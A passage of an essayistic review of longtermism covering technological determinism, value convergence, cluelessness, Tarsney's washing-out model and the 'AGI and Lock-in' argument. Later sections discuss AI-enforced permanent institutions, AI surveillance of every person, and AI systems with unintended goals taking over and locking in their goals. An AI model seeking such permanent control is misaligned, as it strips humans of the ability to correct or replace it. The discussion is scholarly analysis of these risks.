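Dafoe offers a reason why different choices might lead to the same outcome. Societies that reject effective technology are at a disadvantage in military and economic competition, which narrows the paths open to all societies. Strong determinism is therefore most plausible over long periods of fierce competition, while weak determinism is the better description where competition is mild or a single authority can restrain it.

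### Who decides what a machine is for

Critics of determinism often start from the choices people make within a technology. The political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished the decision to adopt a technology at all from later decisions about its design or arrangement. In one of his cases, Cyrus McCormick bought expensive moulding machines for his Chicago reaping machine factory in the 1880s, and they produced worse castings at a higher cost than before. On Winner's account, McCormick bought them to break the union of skilled moulders and abandoned them three years later, once the union had gone. An explanation based only on efficiency would miss this motive.

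Winner also believed that the time for such choices is short. In a passage quoted in Matthew Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism*, Winner wrote that early choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit until the original flexibility is gone. He compared new technologies to laws and the founding of states.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites evidence that the influence in Marx's example ran the other way, from the lords' power to the choice of mill. The historian Marc Bloch's work suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could collect more dues from peasants who had to bring their grain to a central water mill. MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman called this kind of influence the social shaping of technology.

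The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* that inventors and employers can direct technology towards replacing workers or making them more useful. They also argue that ordinary people share in the gains only when they have enough power to insist on it. In the first decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, for example, output grew much faster than most workers' wages.

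These cases are good evidence that people influence who gains from a technology, sometimes for generations, but weaker evidence that they influence which capabilities people will eventually have. Feudal lords could affect how peasants ground their corn, but they did not stop later millers from using steam and electricity.

Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about, because people who think there is no alternative are unlikely to demand a say. Taylor Dotson (2015), building on Winner, examines how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and notes that other scholars recognise an antidemocratic tendency in determinism.

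### Would reflection lead everyone to the same values?

If all capabilities arrive eventually, what people do with them will depend on what they value. If values also converged, most of the choices that Bostrom's conjecture leaves open would lead to the same outcome.

Assadi distinguishes two ways people's ethical views might converge. Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. If so, careful thinkers might come to agree about ethics for the same reason they agree about the shape of the Earth. Subjectivists believe that what is good depends on people's own attitudes, perhaps those they would have after ideal reflection. People might still converge if human minds are so similar that reflection would lead everyone to roughly the same conclusions.

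Much moral disagreement is really about facts, which helps both routes. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) doubts that agreement would go far enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and act on it. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought so, and believed that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

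The realist argument requires people both to discover the moral truth and to care about it. Someone may want to help the poor without wanting to do whatever is best, and would keep helping the poor even after learning that something else was better. A realist could reply that reflection itself produces the desire to do what is best, but that claim also needs defending.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several explanations for past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, besides the possibility that people are discovering moral truths. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that industrialised first and won the great wars happened to hold them. Or they may suit industrial economies, in which case they might not suit an economy where human labour is worthless. Many groups also won better treatment by organising and protesting, which chickens cannot do and digital minds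 might not do if people designed them never to complain.

Present agreement is also weak evidence that different choices would lead to the same outcome. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate goals can agree on them. With far more advanced technology, someone who cares only about pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which someone who cares about satisfying preferences might think hardly worth having.

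The two philosophers also compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If each person's views wander randomly and independently across a plane, each person's expected distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, and the expected distance between any two people is √2 times as large. Four times as much reflection would therefore double the expected gap between them.

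This model leaves out the pull that believers in convergence expect moral facts or a shared human nature to exert on the walkers. A steady enough pull towards the same place would keep them close together however long they walked. The comparison therefore shows only that agreement among people who have barely begun to reflect is weak evidence of where they will end up. The pull of shared human nature could also weaken if people used technology to change their own minds in different ways.

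Different choices could lead to the same outcome even if everyone came to share the same mistaken values. Pressure to conform might make values converge without any reflection. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. But the values people conform to depend on who has the power to apply the pressure, so the outcome of this kind of convergence would depend heavily on earlier events. If Germany had won the Second World War, for example, the pressure might have favoured authoritarian values.

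MacAskill and Moorhouse think a very good future is still possible, and that it is more likely to come from partial agreement, in which people with different values trade and compromise. MacAskill once guessed that, if humanity survives, the future would on average have less than 1 percent of its possible value, and he now says 5 to 10 percent.

### When the order matters

Suppose Bostrom's conjecture is true, and humanity will eventually gain every important capability as long as research continues. The order in which it gains them could still determine what happens along the way. If people learn to make vaccines quickly before anyone learns to engineer a deadly virus, they may survive an attack that would have killed them had the virus come first. If the virus kills everyone, research stops and the conjecture's condition is no longer met.

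The timing of a technology can matter in the same way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make institutions extremely stable. If AGI arrived while a dictatorship was the leading power, the dictatorship might last far longer than if AGI came a century later, after the dictatorship had fallen.

Even if everyone would come to share the same values after a thousand years of reflection, a ruler who made his own values permanent in the first hundred could prevent that agreement from ever having an effect. Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice about full automation is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. But if when it arrives determines who can make their rule permanent, that choice affects the long-run future.

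## The view that the long run cannot be foreseen

A decision can change the long-run future even if nobody can tell whether the change will be for better or worse. Delaying full automation might stop a dictatorship from making its rule permanent, or it might give a dictatorship time to become the leading power. People who could not tell which was more likely would not be choosing the outcome, even though their decision affected it. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that nobody who weighed effects rationally would be guided by a forecast reaching more than a few centuries ahead.

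### Popper's argument

Popper, whose warning about extending trends Stewart accepted, also had a more general argument against long-range prediction. He directed it at historicism, his name for the view that social science can discover where history is heading. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) sets it out in steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
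3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore historicism fails in its main aim.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* reports that Popper found this claim convincing in itself. Someone who could write down today what physicists will discover next century would already have made the discovery.

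But people can often predict that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. Heilbroner thought that scientists could foresee in general terms what technology would do decades ahead, and in his completion conjecture Bostrom forecasts capabilities without specifying the science behind them. If Bostrom is right, Popper's argument may also weaken over time, because new discoveries would change history less once people had every important capability.

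Knowledge could also strongly influence history without changing its broad outline. If competition determines the outcome, a new discovery may change which societies win, but the winners will still be those that use discoveries most effectively. To rule out forecasts of the broad outline, Popper would have to show that this outline depends on what people discover and when.

Physical limits are easier to foresee. The Sun is growing brighter and may make Earth too hot for complex life in about 500 million years. Future discoveries might help people leave Earth, but they are unlikely to change how the Sun ages. Such facts rule out some futures but are not enough to predict which of the others will happen.

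Popper accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and he favoured small reforms whose results people could check. An article on Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies without claiming they were inevitable. Steering needs only conditional predictions, so Popper's argument does not exclude it. But new knowledge can upset conditional predictions too. A treaty that controls a rare material might prevent people from making a weapon for fifty years, then fail when chemists find a substitute. Popper's argument rules out detailed prophecy and is a reason to trust conditional predictions less the further ahead they reach.

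To be useful for steering, a conditional prediction must also concern something that people can change and that matters. Tarsney (2019), in an early draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, confidently predicts that the observable universe will contain more than 100 and fewer than 10^100 stars a billion years from now. This is easy to predict, and useless for making decisions, largely because nobody can do much about the number of stars. Some effects of our choices are also easy to predict but will not matter to anybody. For example, anyone who shines a laser pointer at the sky can be fairly sure that the light will still be crossing distant space in a billion years.

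### Unknown effects and conflicting reasons

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argues against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. He argues that because nobody can foresee most of an act's consequences, consequentialists have no idea which acts are right. The philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks this problem affects anyone who gives consequences some weight. In *Cluelessness* (2016), she separates simple cases from complex ones and argues that the problem is serious only in the complex ones.

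Her simple example is a person who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them, and then other people whose paths they cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child will do different things and have different descendants, so the effects of helping may grow over the centuries and come to matter far more than the help itself.

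Greaves points out that the many unknown effects, some good and some bad, will almost certainly not cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit of value at random, the total tends to drift away from zero in either direction, as the walkers in MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison drift from their starting point. The expected distance from zero is about 80 units after 10,000 effects and about 800 after a million. So nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping the old lady will make history go better.

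These effects do cancel out in expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Helping the lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. With equal probabilities, the unknown effects add nothing to the expected difference between the two acts, leaving only the foreseeable benefit to the lady, which favours helping her.

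Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle produces contradictions if we apply it without limits. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" seems to give a probability of one half that it is red, while dividing them into ten colours, including red, seems to give one tenth.

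Greaves concludes that the principle needs restrictions, though nobody yet knows exactly what they are. We would lose too much by giving up such reasoning altogether, because doctors usually rely on something like it when they draw conclusions from medical trials. Mason (2004) similarly argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* that we cannot do without the principle in practical reasoning, even though nobody can defend it independently.

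Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue in *On the prospects of longtermism* that accidental effects are more likely to be harmful than beneficial, because it is easier to harm than to benefit. This need not change the comparison in Greaves's example, since walking past the lady would have accidental effects too. The asymmetry matters more when one option disturbs the world much more than the other.

In the complex cases, people have particular reasons to expect a large long-run difference, but the reasons conflict and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation to a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. A child who survives may live another sixty years and have children, and lower child mortality also affects how many children other families have. If the net result is a larger population, its effects could outweigh the benefit to the child, and there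 are reasonable arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical, so indifference does not justify treating them as equally strong.

One response is to settle on a probability and act on it. Greaves takes this seriously, but she also explores whether a reasonable person would keep a range of probabilities when the evidence does not favour any one of them. In an invented example, an act will do either 10 units of good, with probability q, or 10 units of harm. Its expected value is 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10. If the evidence permits any value of q from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected value could be anything from −2 to 4, so the evidence does not determine whether the act is better than doing nothing.

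Greaves is not sure how much this should trouble anyone. People choosing a career and governments deciding whether to go to war also face conflicting reasons that they cannot weigh exactly, and most people accept that they must use their judgement. This is a good reason to keep making decisions, but it is weak evidence that anyone can foresee the long run. Someone in the wrong career usually finds out within a few years, whereas nobody alive today will see how a choice about the next ten thousand years turns out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* is more pessimistic than Greaves and argues that her distinction fails. If it does, the reasoning that seemed to resolve the simple cases may not work even for them.

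Other replies to Lenman defend consequentialism without making the future easier to foresee. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares the problem to scepticism about the external world, which should trouble people who believe in a real world just as much as cluelessness should trouble consequentialists. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that we must settle what matters before asking whether we can track it. Even if both points are correct, humanity might still be unable to choose its long-run future.

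Even Greaves's solution to the simple cases, which is to ignore the far future when people expect their choice to make no difference there, does not help them steer it. To change the far future on purpose, people must make choices with systematic long-run effects, and many of those choices look like complex cases. One example is whether to create a singleton, because there is no agreed way to weigh the danger of unguided evolution against that of permanent oppression.

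### Tarsney's model of effects that wash out

Sometimes people can tell which option is better for the next century, but later events undo the difference. This is called washing out. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023 version) measures how much washing out it would take to undermine longtermism, which he defines as the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on the possible effects on the far future.

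He considers attempts to put the world into a better state that lasts. Such an attempt matters in the long run only if the worse state would also have lasted. Abolishing a cruel practice makes little long-run difference if the practice soon returns, or if others would soon have abolished it anyway.

Tarsney uses the term "exogenous nullifying event" for an event that ends the difference an earlier action made, so that it no longer matters whether the action succeeded. Suppose people prevent a disaster that would have killed everyone. A later disaster that does kill everyone nullifies their success. The difference would also end if, had humanity died out, another intelligent species would have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere to take its place.

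If events that would nullify an effect occur at a constant yearly rate r, the probability that the effect survives for t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1/1,000, the probability of surviving 10,000 years is e^(−10), or about 0.00005. At a rate of 1/1,000,000, it is e^(−0.01), or about 0.99.

| Yearly rate r | Average wait for an event | Probability of surviving 10,000 years | Probability of surviving 1 million years |
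|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.00005 | almost 0 |
| 0.000135 | about 7,400 years | 0.26 | almost 0 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 million years | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.000000012 | about 83 million years | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The rates 0.000135 and 0.000000012 are the thresholds at which Tarsney's conclusion changes. To find them, he compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which he starts counting benefits. He assumes that all human labour over that period could raise this probability by one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, the increase from the research, p, is 2 × 10^(−14). He chose this figure to be unfavourable to longtermism. The expected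 benefit of the research is then

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where v(t) is the yearly value of having a civilisation at time t, and the integral runs from the year 3022 until life becomes impossible.

If humanity stays on Earth, Tarsney sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, roughly today's level. Multiplying by p gives 0.00012 healthy years per year. The effect lasts 1/r years on average, so the total is about 0.00012/r, which exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012. If people instead settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the space they occupy grows with the cube of time, so much more is at stake later on. The total from the research then exceeds 10,000 if r is below 0.000135.

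Tarsney finds it plausible, though not obvious, that r is below the threshold for a civilisation that settles space. For one that stays on Earth, r would have to be extremely low. Both thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If $1 million could raise the probability of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system supported a hundred times as much value as it does today, the threshold for an Earth-bound civilisation would loosen to about 0.006.

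Nobody knows the rate r, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1/1,000 or 1/1,000,000. An effect then has about a 50 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years, which is the average of its chances under the two rates. Averaging the rates first would wrongly give a chance of less than 1 percent. As Tarsney explains in a footnote, the longer an effect lasts, the more likely it is that the rate was low.

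However, this reasoning can make a decision depend on very unlikely possibilities. In a summary of the paper, Thornley gives an example in which the research is worth over a hundred billion times as much as the health programmes. That result requires only a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles space, a one in a thousand chance that r is then at most 1/1,000,000, and a one in a million chance that an average star then supports at least 10^25 lives at a time. If the last two are independent, the probability that all three hold is one in a trillion. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives if people are willing to maximise expected value even when tiny probabilities decide the answer, and that otherwise the case for it is less clear.

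A tiny chance of an enormous benefit may be a good reason to donate, but it does not amount to steering the future, because the preferred outcome would still be very unlikely. However, p is tiny because it reflects a single donor's budget. Humanity acting together could change much more, and its main difficulty would be making the change last. Even if nullifying events occurred at the fairly high rate of 1/1,000 a year, half of all effects would last about 690 years or longer, enough to shape civilisation for centuries though not for millions of years.

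In the model, r is also fixed, whatever people choose. If people could build institutions that are hard to overturn, they could lower r for the things they cared about.

### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that many present choices have far-future effects that are both large and predictable. In *The Scope of Longtermism*, he argues that the probability of an effect may fall faster than its size grows. The largest effects would then add little to expected value, since an effect ten times as large but a hundredth as likely adds a tenth as much. They would dominate if probability fell more slowly than size grew. Thorstad also thinks that possible benefits and harms may cancel out in expected value when there is little evidence, and that nobody may have thought of the options with the best long-term effects. He accepts some exceptions, such as searching for asteroids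 that might hit Earth, where the danger and the remedy are both well understood.

*Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* shows how continuing danger limits the value of surviving this century. Suppose each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and each century that humanity survives has value v. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if the risk is 20 percent. Removing this century's risk entirely raises it to v/r, or 5v. The gain is v, the value of one century, whatever the risk.

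The usual reply is that we may be living through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is weak, but even a small chance that it is true changes the result greatly. If the risk fell from 20 percent to one in a million per century after this one, removing this century's risk would be worth 200,000v. If there is only a 1 percent chance of such a fall, the expected gain is still about 2,000v. The dispute is therefore largely about whether it is reasonable to put the chance far below 1 percent, or to disregard small chances altogether.

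The lock-in that MacAskill and Assadi describe would make some effects last, but people would still need to know which values and institutions to prefer.

### Ranking options without predicting the future

To make that choice, people need only a reliable ranking of their options, and as Greaves points out, they can compare two acts without estimating the total value of each. Suppose two policies would have foreseeable effects worth a and b, and that everything else in the future is worth an unknown amount X whichever policy people choose. The difference between them is (a + X) − (b + X), or a − b, so X does not affect the ranking even if it is enormous and completely unpredictable. The officials who fought smallpox could prefer a world without the disease without foreseeing the politics or technology of later centuries.

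In practice X is never exactly the same for both options. The ranking is still reasonable if people have no grounds to expect X to be better under one option than the other, as in Greaves's simple cases. It becomes doubtful if the choice changes X in ways that people have reasons both to welcome and to fear, as with a singleton. The ranking must be more reliable the longer the results of the choice will last, because people may never be able to correct a lasting mistake.

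## The view that lasting choices will soon be possible

In Tarsney's model, later events undo what people achieve at a rate nobody can change. Some writers think advanced AI will let people lower this rate, perhaps almost to zero, and may do so within the lifetimes of people alive today. Whatever people chose after that could last as long as civilisation.

The most detailed argument for this view is in *AGI and Lock-in*, which first appeared in 2022. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that AGI would let people build an institution that pursued a chosen set of values for at least millions of years. The values could be almost anything, such as democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons or reverence for one religion. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution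 and let it defend itself, and ask whether it could then last.

### How an institution could keep its values

The institution would first have to record its values in enough detail to guide later decisions. Writing does this poorly: people still consult the Bible, but nobody can work out from it what its writers would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies raise. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, such as an upload of one of its founders or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. Later officials could then put new questions to it.

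The stored mind must not change as computers copy it and wear out. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit, the 0 or 1 in which computers store information, has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, and the probability of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

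or about 0.03 percent. With five copies it is about 0.001 percent. The institution would have to repeat the vote regularly and repair any copy that disagreed, so small chances of error would add up. After a thousand votes, the chance of at least one wrong result would be about 26 percent with three copies but only 1 percent with five.

Real hardware is far more reliable than this. In ordinary computer memory, the chance of a given bit flipping on a given day is about 1.5 in 100 billion. At that rate, keeping five copies and correcting them by a daily majority vote would very probably keep a million gigabytes free of errors for a billion years. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy in it, so the institution would also have to keep copies in many places.

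A dominant institution would next need AI systems that acted on the stored values. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution would face an easier version, because it could manage with AI of roughly human ability. It could also forbid unaligned systems, so its own would not have to compete with them, and it could use slow and expensive methods of testing and inspection. The AI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly, since the founders might prefer an AI system that mostly shared their values to a long line of human successors who each changed those values a little.

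An aligned system could still change as it learned about the world. To guard against this, the institution could restart the original version whenever it faced an important decision. That version would not have drifted, and would need to learn only the facts relevant to the decision. The institution could start many such copies, brief them in different ways and let them argue. It could also periodically reset the systems that did routine work, and have other copies supervise the systems that needed long experience.

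Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. Natural disasters threaten people mainly by throwing up dust that blocks out the Sun for years, and AI systems with nuclear power or stored energy could wait for it to clear. By one estimate, the risk that a natural disaster will destroy human civilisation this century is about 1 in 10,000. If that risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years, and a civilisation of machines should have a better chance.

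Against human enemies, the institution could in principle assign a loyal AI system to watch each person. In 2022, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimated that computing power at least equal to a human brain's could be rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy then produced. Constant surveillance would therefore have to wait until computing was much cheaper, which they expect to happen. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for parts of space that it did not control.

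They are most confident about storing values and suppressing disruption, and less confident about alignment and drift. They think a society could more easily stay stable for millions of years on Earth than for trillions in space, because an institution that stayed on Earth could forbid change. Leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

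### Exact storage and changing judgement

A text can stay the same while people change how they apply it. The US constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, and courts now use those words to forbid punishments that were common then. An institution could similarly keep an exact record of its founders' values and still do something they would have hated.

Suppose a civilisation has fixed the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds what looks like a convincing argument that a new kind of mind would feel twice as much pleasure for the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems accept it because they share a weakness in how they reason. They rebuild everything accordingly and produce something other than pleasure, even though the stored goal has not changed.

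A majority vote would not help here, because the errors are not independent. If three copies of a mind share a weakness that a bad argument has a 1 percent chance of exploiting, the chance that the majority will be fooled is also 1 percent. It would be about 0.03 percent if their errors were independent. Briefing the copies differently removes mistakes that depend on the order in which they learned things, but not mistakes that come from how they all think. Reviewers with a different design might catch some of these, but it would be harder to show that they held exactly the same values.

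Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a very cautious institution could avoid dangerous arguments by stopping all philosophical inquiry, and if necessary all technological progress, so that its AI systems never encountered a question the founders had not settled. This might work, but the losses could be enormous. If the institution stopped progress too early, for instance, it could not leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. Founders who cared mainly about staying in power might accept such losses, but those who wanted their successors to keep learning what was good could not, so this safeguard is available mostly to people with rigid values.

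If moral reflection leads everyone to the same values, institutions that kept reflecting would also become more alike, and only those that refused would stay different.

### Why history has been unstable, and what could change

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill argues that the failure of past rulers to make their regimes last for ever is a poor guide to the future. Many have wanted this and none has managed it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. But history could be unpredictable now and still settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

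The title is his term for effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. He prefers it to "lock-in" because that word suggests a state nobody can leave, while in many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change course at any time but never do.

The deaths of rulers have been one source of change. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI system to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But without such copies, a longer life might do little to keep a ruler in power. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that *AGI and Lock-in* mentions, the average dictator would have held power for only about four more years if people did not age, evidently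 because most dictators lost power for other reasons.

Succession also brings change, because children and new officials do not share all their predecessors' values. People may one day be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their children. A dictator would not need to spy on subjects who had all been designed to approve of him. Even without a dictator, each generation could fix its own moral views in the next. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better ideas replace them. If moral progress also depends on new generations bringing better ideas, designing successors to share existing views could end it.

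People might also make their own views permanent. With precise enough control over their brains or their code, religious zealots could make themselves so certain of their faith that no evidence would ever change their minds. Social pressure might lead more moderate people to do something similar. This would matter in the long run mainly if those who changed themselves also kept power for a very long time.

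New technology has upset many settled arrangements. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. If people eventually obtain every important capability, as Bostrom conjectures, there will be no major new technologies left to cause such changes. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid mistakes.

The remaining source of change is outsiders. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A single dominant power would face no such outside pressure. Several powers could also bind themselves with a treaty that AI systems enforced, if each could check what the others' systems were designed to do. That would ease the commitment problem that Fearon identified, although a hidden flaw in these systems would be as dangerous as a hidden flaw in warhead inspection software.

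### How much could this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. This is his own judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, the variance is 2,500. If events this century then move the probability of the good outcome to either 79 or 21 percent, the variance falls by about a third, to about 1,660.

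MacAskill expects most of the fall to come from events other than human extinction or AI systems taking power. He thinks the effects of extinction might not last, though many people who worry about the far future treat it as the one event whose effects are sure to. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50 percent. If both chances are 50 percent, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases, and preventing extinction is worth about 75 percent less than it first seems, assuming that the replacements would be as good as human civilisation.

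Someone who replies that they would probably be worse is predicting which of two civilisations would be better in the very long run. That person can hardly dismiss all other such predictions as impossible, but could still say that some comparisons are much harder than others.

A fall in variance means only that the outcome has become more settled. A war or an accident could settle it as firmly as a decision, so someone could accept MacAskill's estimate and still doubt that anyone will choose the outcome.

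### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for 10 years. In that time they make it very likely that they will last another 20, then use those 20 years to prepare for another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether such a regime lasts for ever depends on how quickly its risk of falling declines. With a constant risk of 10 percent in each term of office, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten terms and almost no chance of surviving a hundred. If the risk halves each term, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the chance that it never falls is

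0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

A regime can be certain to fall eventually even if its risk of falling declines every term. This is the case if the risk is 10 percent in the first term, half of 10 percent in the second, a third of 10 percent in the third and so on. To have any chance of lasting forever, the regime must reduce the risk fast enough that the risks of all future terms add up to a finite number.

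| Risk of falling in each term | Survives 10 terms | Survives 100 terms | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| 10%, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of that | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 10%, halving each term | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A regime could also shape the far future without lasting forever. In MacAskill's example, each term is twice as long as the one before, so 17 terms total about 1.3 million years. Even with a constant 10 percent risk of ending in each term, the regime would have about a 17 percent chance of surviving that long.

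These figures follow from assumptions that nobody has shown a real regime could meet. Rulers can reduce the dangers they know about, but a danger they have not thought of may stay the same or grow. Even a small risk would eventually end the regime if it never declined, though at one in a million per term this would take a million terms on average.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that lock-in would also be easier to begin gradually. Its founders could spread the effort over centuries, improve their technology as they went, and even put off deciding which values to preserve. MacAskill thinks America's founders may have already begun such a process. If the United States reaches superintelligent AI first and builds a world order on its liberal ideals, some of the founders' values could last for an extremely long time.

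### Would rulers want permanence?

Being able to lock in the future is not a reason to do it, and most people might refuse. Most modern governments try to improve people's lives, which involves changing things.

People who are not tyrants might also want some things to last. Almost everyone might agree to ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, and many would like to protect basic rights permanently. Rulers might also seek stability for selfish reasons. If AGI made wars and upheavals happen much faster, they would have to make society unusually stable to be safe during their own lifetimes, and extending that stability might then take little extra effort. MacAskill adds that holding power helps people to promote whatever they value, and that giving it up may look irresponsible if a fascist could take over later.

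Holden Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that a society that rejects lock-in can still choose it later, but one that favours it for only a few years may never be able to reverse it. If there were a 1 percent chance each century that people would choose lock-in, the chance of their choosing it within 500 centuries would be over 99 percent.

The calculation assumes that the 1 percent never falls. An open society could try to reduce it, just as a regime could reduce its own risk of collapse. If it did so fast enough, the society might stay open forever, which would also be a lasting choice.

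The historical part of the argument is open to dispute. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls three of his claims contentious: that society is now fairly plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that early plasticity tends to give way to rigidity. The argument that lasting choices will be feasible does not depend on this historical pattern, because it is based on what digital minds could do. The argument that rulers would use the opportunity relies more on how they have behaved in the past.

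If alignment fails, rulers may never get the choice. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the most likely result would then be a world run by AI systems with goals nobody intended. Those systems might use the same methods to make their goals last. The future would be settled early, as this view predicts, but humans would not have chosen it.

### Rivals and defensible stars

Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could remove most sources of change inside a society, but sees less reason to expect it to end competition between societies. Even if a government completely controls its own people, another government can still attack it. He describes himself as "far from confident" about lock-in, and thinks this century could be extraordinarily important even without lock-in.

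He gives several reasons why competition might end anyway. Whoever first automated research could, within months, gain a lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide the galaxy between them. Or settlements in space might be so much easier to defend than to attack that nobody would try to conquer one.

This last possibility is an extreme form of defensive advantage, one of Assadi's three conditions. MacAskill argues that if people could defend star systems indefinitely, the first owners could keep them. They might trade or give some away, but the result would still depend heavily on the first allocation. Settlement could also begin soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other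 galaxies. Each would carry an AI system and tiny robots to build industry on arrival.

Nobody knows whether stars would be so easy to defend. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. The advantage in defending stars would be permanent only if no later invention ended it.

Even perfect defence would not stop a race to arrive first. If each group could keep whatever it reached, those that spent everything on faster expansion might claim the most. Competition would then decide who owned the stars, and defence would make the result permanent. People could avoid this by agreeing on an allocation before anyone left, but defence was supposed to make that kind of coordination unnecessary.

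In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that MacAskill's book conflates two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any deviation, or competition in a stable universe might continue until the fittest values became the most common. Values would be equally settled in both cases, but someone would have selected them only in the first.

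Karnofsky includes both among his possible futures, along with a third in which change stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people have acted to keep it that way. He argues that if this century determines which of the three happens, its effects will be very large in every case.

### How few people could decide

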